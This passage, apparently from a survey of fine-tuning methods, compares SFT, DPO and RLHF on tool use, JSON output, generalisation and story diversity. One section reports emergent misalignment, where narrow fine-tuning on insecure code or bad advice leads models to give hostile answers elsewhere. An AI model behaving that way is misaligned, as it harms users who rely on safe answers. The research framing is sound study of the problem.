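| Answer quality (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 2.71 |

F1 combines the share of selected tools that were right with the share of right tools that the model selected. Before training, F1 was 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.33 for the larger one, so SFT accounts for most of the improvement in choosing tools.

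Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's less accurate tool use. DPO increased its average number of tool calls from 5.8 to 7.0, and the unhelpful results often filled its context window (the maximum amount of text it can process at once) before it reached an answer. The 32B SFT model often stopped without answering, so many of the rejected attempts were unfinished, and DPO pushed the model away from stopping early.

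This is plausible, but the evidence covers only two model sizes, and the DPO stage used queries that the SFT stage had not. Some of the gain at 32B also came from repairing damage done by SFT, which had raised the share of unanswered questions from 32.1% to 43.9%. These measures concern the model's judgement about which tool to call and when to finish, not whether individual calls fitted their schemas.

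### Four errors on one ticket

The customer's message was "You charged me twice for order 4471. I want one payment back." Four things can go wrong in the JSON:

| Error | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning with a validator | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax: no closing brace | Makes it rare | Can reduce it if the pairs show it | Makes it rare | Rules it out, unless a length limit cuts off the output |
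| Missing field: no `refund_requested` | Makes it rare | Can reduce it if the pairs show it | Makes it rare | Rules it out, unless a length limit cuts off the output |
| Invented field: `"priority": "high"` | Makes it rare | Can reduce it if the pairs show it | Makes it rare if the schema forbids extra fields | Rules it out if the schema forbids extra fields |
| Wrong value: `"category": "delivery"` | Reduces it if the demonstrations are right | Can reduce it if the pairs show it | No effect, unless the reward also checks values | Blocks only values outside the schema |

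Validation and constrained decoding stop invented fields only if the schema forbids them. This condition is easy to overlook because JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, allows extra fields by default. The ticket schema permits exactly three fields, so a validator would reject an added `priority` field, and constrained decoding would prevent the model from writing it.

A wrong value such as `delivery` is harder to catch because it is a permitted category and passes the validator. SchemaBench's complex-schema task cannot detect this kind of error, because the model makes up the content and any valid content counts as correct.

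Reinforcement learning can address wrong values if the developer has reference answers to compare outputs with. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) describes such a reward for converting manufacturing records. It is the average of two scores, one for the share of fields whose values match the reference answer and one for how close the output's length is to the reference's. On the ticket, an output with the wrong category would match on two fields out of three and score about 0.8, compared with 1 for a correct output and 0 for one that does not parse. The developer needs a reference answer for every ticket, and could use those answers equally well as SFT demonstrations.

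DPO can target wrong values directly through the choice of rejected outputs. The ticket pair used so far teaches the model about quotation marks but not categories. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs for extracting structured records from text. They made each rejected output by introducing a single mistake into the correct output that still satisfied the schema: deleting a record, adding a false one, changing a label or linking records incorrectly. About 60% of the pairs imitated errors that the SFT model made on held-out data, and the rest came from ambiguities that expert annotators had identified.

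Pairs of near-identical outputs are realistic but difficult for ordinary DPO, because few tokens differ between them and training may make the chosen output less likely. Fodeh and colleagues therefore added an SFT-style term that raises the probability of tokens in the chosen output when the model's confidence in them is low. On SciERC, a dataset of entities and relations in scientific abstracts, their method improved measures of labels and links by 11.6% relative to SFT. It also beat the strongest DPO variants they tested in every comparison.

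SFT had already taught the format, and the gain came on decisions such as which of two similar labels fits a passage. These decisions have right answers, whereas OpenAI recommends DPO for subjective qualities. If constrained decoding already guarantees the ticket's syntax and fields, a developer could use all the preference data for choices between labels, such as `billing` and `delivery`.

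## Experiments on new kinds of input

Researchers call inputs that resemble a model's training data in-distribution and other inputs out-of-distribution. For a model trained to summarise Reddit posts, a news article is out-of-distribution. Researchers report either the score on out-of-distribution inputs or the generalisation gap, which is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. Two models can have very different gaps but do almost equally well on out-of-distribution inputs. For example, a model that scores 90 in-distribution and 58 out-of-distribution has a gap of 32, while one that scores 63 and 59 has a gap of 4.

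### SFT, best-of-n and RLHF on the same tasks

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an experiment that later comparisons build on, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared plain SFT of LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, with two methods that add a reward model. In best-of-n, the SFT model generates n outputs (here 16) and the reward model selects one. In RLHF, PPO trains the SFT model further, with β set to 0.05. Best-of-n does not change the language model's parameters, so it helps separate the benefit of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

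The summarisation experiment used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested the models on unseen posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The instruction-following experiment used models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier research project whose demonstrations came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. One test set used instructions of the same kind as in training, and another, AlpacaEval, drew on other public datasets. The hardest set, Sequential Instructions, combined several steps in each task, such as sorting five emotions into two groups and explaining each choice. GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a reference.

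Best-of-16 produced the best summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three lost a similar amount in the move to news, so RLHF was better than SFT but no more robust to the change. The reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell only from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries, where the human raters also agreed with each other less often. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16 did worse on news mainly because the SFT model wrote worse candidates for it to choose from.

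On instruction following, RLHF performed best, ahead of best-of-16. The generalisation gaps were about equal on AlpacaEval, but RLHF had a much smaller gap on Sequential Instructions. This result is the main evidence for the claim that RLHF generalises better than SFT when new inputs are very different from the training inputs.

The comparison favours RLHF in two ways. First, as in the earlier studies, RLHF was applied after SFT and used additional human judgements. Second, text-davinci-003 supplied both the demonstrations and the reference answers in the instruction task, so a model that imitated it perfectly would win only half the time.

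There is also some doubt about the judge. As a check, people compared the summaries with the references for 25 inputs from each test set:

| Win rate against the reference | RLHF | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, judged by GPT-4 | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit, judged by people | 48% | 40% |
| News, judged by GPT-4 | 24% | 8% |
| News, judged by people | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4 preferred RLHF on news, while people saw no difference. The sample is far too small to overturn the main result, but it provides no evidence that people prefer RLHF on news.

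The loss of variety was much clearer. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each post, and also compared single summaries of different posts. They report exact scores for OPT, another family of open models, trained on part of the Reddit data. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Measure of variety | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences (EAD), same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
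| Embedding distance, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Distinct word sequences (EAD), different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were nearly identical, with an embedding distance of 0.06. Across different posts, RLHF did not change the variety of this model's summaries, though it reduced variety slightly in LLaMA and more clearly in the smallest OPT model. The evidence that RLHF makes answers to different prompts alike is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it makes repeated answers to one prompt alike. For instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety and suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers.

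Kirk and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that higher values produced less variety and generally worse summaries. In theory, raising β should have restored some variety, because the RLHF optimum approaches the SFT model as β grows. The most likely explanation is that PPO did not reach the optimum, but they did not establish this.

### Training both methods on the same pairs

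A fairer test lets SFT use the preference labels too, by training on the chosen outputs. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) did this for safety in six languages, starting from a version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. A larger model produced the safety data by rephrasing a small set of harmful prompts, while people wrote the test prompts.

SFT on the chosen outputs reduced harmful answers by 56.6%. Running DPO after that SFT stage reduced them by 54.7% relative to the starting model, so training on the contrast with rejected outputs gave no further reduction. The researchers still favour DPO for its balance of safety and general quality, because its answers to ordinary prompts beat the starting model's in 71% of comparisons.

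The experiment also tested transfer between two kinds of harm. People everywhere recognise "global" harms, such as encouraging suicide, while "local" harms depend on a culture or its history. Training only on local harms reduced global ones by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did. The training examples most similar to the test are therefore not always the most effective.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests of Kirk and colleagues to DPO, ORPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which needs only single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable. It again used LLaMA 7B but scored factual accuracy, safety, brevity and other qualities separately. All the methods were about equally accurate on familiar instructions. On new ones, DPO and KTO did best and SFT did worst. The preference methods' answers were also generally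 less varied in meaning.

DPO and PPO did best on safety, while ORPO's scores fell sharply on new prompts. The SFT model is a poor baseline for safety because it was trained only on general instructions, while the preference stages added safety data. The accuracy result is more informative, although a preference stage still adds training and data that the SFT model didn't have.

### Data from the new domain

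A developer who knows what the new inputs will be can train on some of them. In their domain-shift study, Karouzos and colleagues compared this with changing the training objective. They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. PPO and GRPO used scores from a reward model trained on preferences, so they count as preference optimisation here.

The study tested three changes of domain, from Reddit posts to news summaries, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence and physical harm. In each case, human preferences came only from the first domain. For the second domain, a larger "teacher" model wrote new responses. SFT trained the model to imitate these responses, while the preference methods used them as the chosen responses and the original human-written ones as the rejected responses.

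For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, a judge model preferred the trained model's output to the human reference this often:

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
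| SFT on the teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 12.3 |
| SFT, then DPO, with the teacher's news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 |

DPO on Reddit preferences raised the win rate on news by 22 points over SFT alone. Adding human-written news summaries to the SFT data helped almost as much, without any preference labels. When the SFT data included the teacher's news summaries, SFT alone did best, and adding DPO lowered the score by 5 points.

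In the table, DPO and GRPO scored almost the same on news, and DPO has a larger gap between Reddit and news because it did much better on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as brittle because of this gap and GRPO as robust because its gap is small, but the scores suggest a milder conclusion.

The teacher's summaries could have helped because they were better written or because they were about news. To find out which, the researchers also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts. SFT on those summaries reached only 44.2% on news, so most of the gain came from matching the domain. A tenth of the teacher's news summaries was enough to reach 83.7%.

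The 83% figure still depends on a judge that may share the teacher's preferences, since both are language models. The cooking test shows how much scores can depend on the judge's instructions. A model trained on engineering answers explained why vegetables go under a roasting turkey in terms of dripping fat, smoke and the risk of fire, and the standard judge rated such answers helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalise the wrong kind of expertise, the engineering-trained DPO model's score fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the score of the one trained on the teacher's cooking answers rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

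The gain on news came with a large loss of variety. Embedding distance between summaries of the same article was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit. It fell to 0.07–0.08 when methods that train on a fixed dataset used the teacher's news summaries. PPO and GRPO kept more variety under the same treatment, at 0.22 and 0.25. Training on the teacher's text also reduced the score for distinct word sequences from 0.86 to 0.51.

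Much of the sameness came from the teacher's writing habits. About 10% of the student's summaries began "The article discusses" and went on to what "the author" argued or described. The teacher used this template 10.5% of the time, which is consistent with the student copying its teacher's proportions. The template appeared in only about 0.2% of the human references.

### Does SFT memorise?

A stronger claim about SFT comes from Chu and colleagues, who argue that it memorises its training data while reinforcement learning learns rules that carry over. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on their card game with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, then tested it with the cards worth 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, they trained with compass directions and tested with instructions such as "left" and "slightly right". Each task had a version in text and another with images:

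| Test with the changed rule | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are accuracy per step. Where SFT did worst, the starting model could already follow the changed rule, so SFT had destroyed an existing ability. In these experiments, the model also needed an initial SFT stage before reinforcement learning so that it would produce answers in a usable format.

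Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the training prompts. If every prompt says that the jack is worth 10, a model can reach a low loss without using that sentence. They tested this with problems whose prompts announced a new rule but whose checker still applied the old one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained by SFT on the card game, solved 68% of these problems, close to its 71% on ordinary ones, so it had learned to play but ignored the new rule.

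They then varied the card values across the training prompts, added worked reasoning to the demonstrations, or did both. The results for the same model on the card game were:

| Training | Original rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
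| SFT on reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

With varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT beat reinforcement learning on everything except five-card games. Lin and colleagues overstate the effect of varied prompts on the card game when they say that these resolve the failure Chu and colleagues reported. Under the same changed rule, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts alone raised success only from 0% to 6%, and nearly all the improvement came from the reasoning.

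Varied prompts worked much better in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Training with random words as the names for the moves raised Llama's success rate from 0% to 91% on a test that used numbers instead of "up" and "down".

The reasoning demonstrations were correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore does not show that SFT could produce equally good reasoning without reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline also looks weak in places. After reinforcement learning, Llama solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, compared with 92% after SFT on plain answers.

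Even so, the experiment refutes the broad claim that imitation can only memorise. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies the same gap in models that take images, and tries to close it by filtering the SFT data. But Lin and colleagues, like Chu and colleagues, used a checking program to compute the reward, so neither of their experiments compares demonstrations with preferences.

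### When judging is easier than producing

One reason comparisons might generalise better is that a rule for recognising good answers can be simpler than a procedure for writing them. A sudoku solution, for example, is easy to check but can be hard to find. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this "generation–verification gap" to explain a puzzle about preference training.

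RLHF-style training often works better than DPO, even though both can learn from the same preference pairs. When they do, RLHF gets no extra information about what people prefer, because its reward model is trained on those same pairs and no person has judged the outputs sampled during training.

In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same ideal result. Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of preference pairs, provided that the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as DPO and both methods find their optima.

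Their explanation of why RLHF still does better in practice goes as follows:

1. The judges' preferences follow a fairly simple rule, such as "covers the main points and leaves out the rest".
2. A reward model can learn such a rule from fewer pairs than a language model needs to learn how to write good summaries.
3. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well under this simple rule, which rules out many others that would fit the pairs equally well.

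To test it, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the DPO model started from the same SFT model and used the same preference pairs. They used DPO as the optimiser in both the direct and the reward-model versions, which removed any difference between PPO and DPO as algorithms. They found evidence against three other explanations: that RLHF merely stays closer to the reference model, that sampling during training makes the computation easier, and that reward models can use a wider range of data. They found the least evidence against the generation–verification gap, but could not rule out some contribution from the other explanations.

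These experiments compare two ways of using preferences, so they don't show that preferences beat demonstrations. Applying the idea to new kinds of input is a further step, but it is plausible because a rule about covering the main points applies to news as well as to Reddit posts, whereas a model trained on Reddit demonstrations also learns Reddit's tone. Kirk and colleagues measured a small drop in reward-model accuracy, from 75.8% to 71.6%, which is consistent with this explanation.

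*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the generalisation error of preference training. The bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. A move to a new domain could easily break the second assumption.

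### Where DPO adds little

Under Swamy and colleagues' account, a separate judge should help little when judging an answer is no easier than producing one. Two-label classification is the extreme case, because ruling out one label identifies the correct one.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The best accuracy on held-out questions was 89.87% with SFT, 89.46% with DPO alone and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. Adding DPO after SFT gained 0.18 points over SFT alone, or about 73 of the 40,430 test questions. Each result comes from a single run.

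The formulas show why the results are so close. Let $z$ be the logit of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta z)$$

The second follows from Feng and Yang's version of DPO, which leaves out the reference model. Both losses fall as $z$ rises, and the rejected label adds no information. Using more SFT data had a far larger effect, raising accuracy from 78.7% with 2,830 training examples to 88.7% with 283,000.

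Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen outputs and GPT-2's own attempts as the rejected ones. DPO improved the overlap with the originals by at most 0.28 on a 100-point scale, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. Another result from Swamy and colleagues may help explain this. They prove that if training keeps drawing fresh rejected outputs from the model and uses a linear loss in place of DPO's logistic one, the average update is identical to that of SFT. Feng and Yang used a fixed set of rejected outputs and the logistic loss, so the proof does not apply exactly. The training set of 131 sonnets also gave the model little to learn from.

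The study identifies a case where preference pairs repeat what the demonstrations already contain. It provides less evidence about large models or judgements of taste, and the held-out questions and sonnets came from the same sources as the training data.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Generalising further can make a model worse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on demonstrations of insecure code. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, topics unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, because the model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

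Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Training only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a very small addition to a model whose own parameters stay frozen, was enough to cause it.

Models trained on insecure code changed their behaviour in unrelated conversations, which suggests that SFT can teach more than the surface of its examples. The card-game models, by contrast, kept following their training rule when the prompt gave a different one. One possible reason for the difference is that many habits could produce the same demonstrations, and the SFT loss does not specify which one the model should learn. For example, a model could fit the insecure-code data by learning to write insecure code when asked for code, or by learning to be harmful in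 general.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the harm from narrow fine-tuning also spreads unevenly across questions. A model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before the fine-tuning, helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards, so what the model had learned earlier shapes where the harm appears. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

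The insecure-code and bad-advice experiments used demonstrations, so they do not show that preference optimisation would be safer. A preference pair with insecure code as chosen and a secure version as rejected could teach the model the same behaviour, perhaps more directly, since the security flaw would be the main difference between them. Keeping the model close to the reference model might limit how broadly the misalignment spreads. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that uses a KL-divergence loss to find ways of learning a narrow task without broad misalignment. But the usual KL penalty in RLHF applies only to the training prompts, which may be very different from the questions where the harm appears.

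Preference training can damage safe behaviour that a model has already learned. In the safety test by Karouzos and colleagues, an automatic filter passed 95.6% of OLMo-3-7B's answers to prompts about violence after SFT on the teacher's responses. DPO on pairs that favoured those responses then reduced the figure to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO on the same material kept it above 95%.

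## Experiments on variety and invention in writing

Story openings can differ in their wording or in the idea behind them, and a new idea can be good or bad. Studies of creative writing often measure one of these things and draw conclusions about another. Suppose a model answers the library-book prompt three times:

- Leonard's hands trembled as he placed the book on the counter, forty years late.
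- The old man slid an overdue novel across the desk, his fingers shaking.
- After four decades, a nervous Leonard finally gave the librarian her book back.

These openings contain 37 two-word sequences, all different, so the set gets the highest possible score for distinct n-grams. But they all use the same idea, a nervous man handing over the book at the desk. An opening in which the library has become a swimming pool and the lifeguard wonders where to stamp the book would add a new idea. So would one in which Leonard eats the book and turns into a Tuesday. Embedding distance would probably count both as variety, so a reader or a judge model has to judge which is worth having.

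Training can also reduce the variety of ideas in a model's answers with little or no loss of variety in wording, so counting distinct word sequences can miss most of the loss. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%, but the average number of different meanings among its answers to a prompt fell from 2.95 to 2.31. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the share of distinct sequences fell only slightly, from 93.9% to 92.8%, while the number of meanings fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

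### Stories at each stage of training

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) described the loss of variety as well known but anecdotal, and set out to measure how each training step changes variety. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) later measured this in fiction in *Mind the Gap*. They took 53 prompts from a Reddit forum for short stories, each with 50 stories that people had posted before language models were in wide use. Every model wrote 50 stories per prompt, each continuing from the first 20 tokens of a different human story. Without these openings, base models often write something other than a story. The openings also add some variety to every model's output, which may make the differences between models look smaller than they are.

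Besides the Vendi Score, Peeperkorn and colleagues used precision and recall to compare model stories with human ones in embedding space. Precision is the share of model stories that lie close to human stories. Recall is the share of human stories that lie close to model stories, so it falls when people write kinds of story that the model does not.

In all five model families tested, the instruction-trained model wrote less varied stories than its base model. Precision rose and recall fell, so the stories became more like plausible human stories but covered fewer kinds of them. Instruction-trained models usually wrote less varied stories when the prompt used their chat format than when it was plain text to continue.

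For two of the families, OLMo and OLMo 2, the developers had released the model from each training stage. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, but recall and MAUVE fell much more steeply at DPO. MAUVE measures how closely a body of model text resembles human text overall. In OLMo 2, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed little. That stage trains on checkable answers, so it probably put little direct pressure on storytelling.

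Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that DPO is mainly responsible for the loss. Their evidence supports attributing it to the DPO stage better than to DPO as a method, because that stage also introduced new training data and they did not test further SFT on the chosen outputs as an alternative. SFT can cause a large loss by itself, as Klypa and Cherednichenko found with short stories. Peeperkorn and colleagues also relied entirely on automatic measurements, because comparing many long stories would tire human raters.

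They also tested a way to restore some variety when the model writes. At each token, their "conformative decoding" averages the log-probabilities of the instruction-trained model and its base model:

$$\log p_{\text{mix}} = w \log p_{\text{instruct}} + (1 - w) \log p_{\text{base}} + \text{constant}$$

with $w = 0.5$. The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests why this might work. If the instruction-trained model were exactly $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled, and the base model were its reference, then averaging the log-probabilities of whole outputs would give $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/2\beta)$. That is the model one would get by doubling β. In practice the mixing happens token by token and the usual reference is an SFT model, so the equivalence is only rough.

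The method made stories for the same prompt more varied in four of the five model families without reducing precision. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety. The gains were modest, partly because the method considers only the instruction-trained model's most likely tokens, which together make up 95% of its probability. It therefore cannot produce an opening that training has pushed outside that set.

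### Counting only the good outputs

A base model's stories may differ from each other because many of them are incoherent. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore propose measuring variety among outputs that are good enough to use, which they call effective semantic diversity. They report that preference-tuned models often have more of it than SFT models.

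The study's clearest test uses programs. Each of 108 prompts describes a kind of input and asks for any function that processes it. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input, and two programs count as different if their results differ on at least one input. No language model has to judge another's output. Effective variety was 0.77 standard deviations higher in preference-tuned models than in SFT models. Most of the evidence came from reinforcement learning, since the gain for DPO alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

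Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more variety overall because they wrote many more programs that worked. When the comparison included only valid programs, the preference-tuned models' output was more repetitive.

Stories have no such test of validity, so the main experiment on 100 writing prompts used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. For each pair of stories it scored the quality of both and their similarity, all between 0 and 1, and the measure multiplies the results:

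$$d(y_1, y_2) = \text{quality}(y_1) \times \text{quality}(y_2) \times \big(1 - \text{similarity}(y_1, y_2)\big)$$

The score multiplies the dissimilarity between two stories by the quality of each, rather than setting a minimum quality. Two stories with a quality of 0.9 and a dissimilarity of 0.3 score 0.24, while two with a quality and dissimilarity of 0.6 score 0.22. A model can therefore lose half its variety and still score higher if the quality of its stories rises enough.

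Shypula and colleagues report that, on a measure of variety weighted by quality, DPO models scored 0.96 standard deviations higher than SFT models from the same family, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored 2.76 higher. Without the quality weighting, the DPO models' outputs were 1.61 standard deviations less varied than those of the SFT models.

The individual scores that they list for natural language are hard to reconcile with the DPO result. They cover four pairs of SFT and DPO models with three prompt formats each. The average combined score is 16.9 out of 100 for SFT and 16.9 for DPO, and DPO is ahead in six of the twelve comparisons. Two of the pairs, with no examples in the prompt, show how the result can go either way:

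| Score out of 100 | Tülu 2 7B, SFT | Tülu 2 7B, DPO | Tülu 3 70B, SFT | Tülu 3 70B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged quality | 54.0 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 90.2 |
| Dissimilarity | 66.8 | 58.8 | 56.8 | 24.9 |
| Quality and dissimilarity combined | 13.0 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| Distinct four-word sequences (EAD) | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 99.1 |

In the larger model, DPO reduced dissimilarity from 57 to 25. The improvement in quality was only enough to offset a fall to about 33, but the wording score still rose.

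An additional test counted a pair only if the judge gave it more than half marks for both quality and dissimilarity. Preference-tuned models showed a borderline advantage in creative writing (p = 0.050), a somewhat clearer one in argumentative essays (p = 0.032), and none in brainstorming (p = 0.92), where variety matters most. Each of these tests used only ten prompts.

Critics of preference training claim that a preference-tuned model's good outputs resemble each other, and the results on valid programs support this. But Shypula and colleagues are right that users care how many usable ideas they get. Suppose an SFT model writes ten openings, of which four are usable and all different, while a DPO model writes ten usable openings built on five ideas. The DPO model is the better choice because it gives the user five usable ideas instead of four.

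Which model produces more usable ideas can depend on the number of samples. From a hundred story openings, the SFT model might yield 25 usable ideas and the DPO model only eight. Shypula and colleagues sampled 32 outputs per prompt, so their comparison is weak evidence about what happens when someone generates hundreds and uses a reward model to select the good ones.

### Whether raters prefer the familiar

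In theory, preference training should not narrow the choice among equally good stories, because the RLHF optimum keeps equally rewarded openings in the same proportions as the reference model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that it does narrow the choice because raters prefer text that feels familiar when stories are otherwise equally good. They base this on findings from psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to think better of text that is easy to process.

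To put the idea into the reward, they use the log-probability of an output under a base model as a stand-in for familiarity:

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the output and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a term that is the same for every output to a prompt and so cancels.) Substituting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

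$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and training exaggerates the reference model's existing preferences, so the relative probabilities of outputs of equal true quality change.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from an unusually improbable answer to an unusually probable one (two standard deviations apart) raised the chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

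That is good evidence of a correlation, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is probably both more helpful and more likely under a base model, which would look like bias. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings are also only indirect evidence of how people judge stories. Across four other preference datasets, base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52–62% of pairs. GPT-4 labelled one of those datasets, so the cause of the pattern is not unique to human raters.

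*Verbalized Sampling* also estimates α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole output. Suppose two openings are equally good, but the reference model writes one twice as often as the other. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, and the odds become about 104 to 1. If the reward is based on the average instead, the exponent for an output of $L$ tokens is $1 + \alpha/(\beta L)$, and the odds become 2.4 to 1 for openings of 20 tokens and 2.04 to 1 for openings of 200 tokens. On these numbers, the bias would noticeably strengthen a model's preference for familiar one-line jokes but hardly affect its choice of stories. A bias towards the familiar may well contribute to collapse, but the measured α does not establish that it is the main cause.

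### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a spread of jokes is a spread, rather than one particular joke. They prove that such a response could in principle reproduce the base model's whole distribution, but not that real models do this.

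They tested the method on a range of models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, with 30 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. An embedding model measured variety and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, both out of 100. For a smaller set of topics, people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
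|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: embedding distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories: judged quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Stories: human rating of variety | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes: embedding distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes: judged quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Jokes: human rating of variety | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced almost all the gain. A model that writes five jokes in one response has the first four in its context when it writes the fifth, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. For stories, human raters found almost no benefit from a plain list and a modest benefit from a list with probabilities.

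*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them after 100 answers when simply asked for all of them, compared with 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 92.4% and 89.3% respectively. Another prompt that didn't ask for probabilities did worse than Verbalized Sampling on both models (76.3% for GPT-4o and 83.0% for Llama), so the wording and placement of a request may matter more than whether it mentions probabilities.

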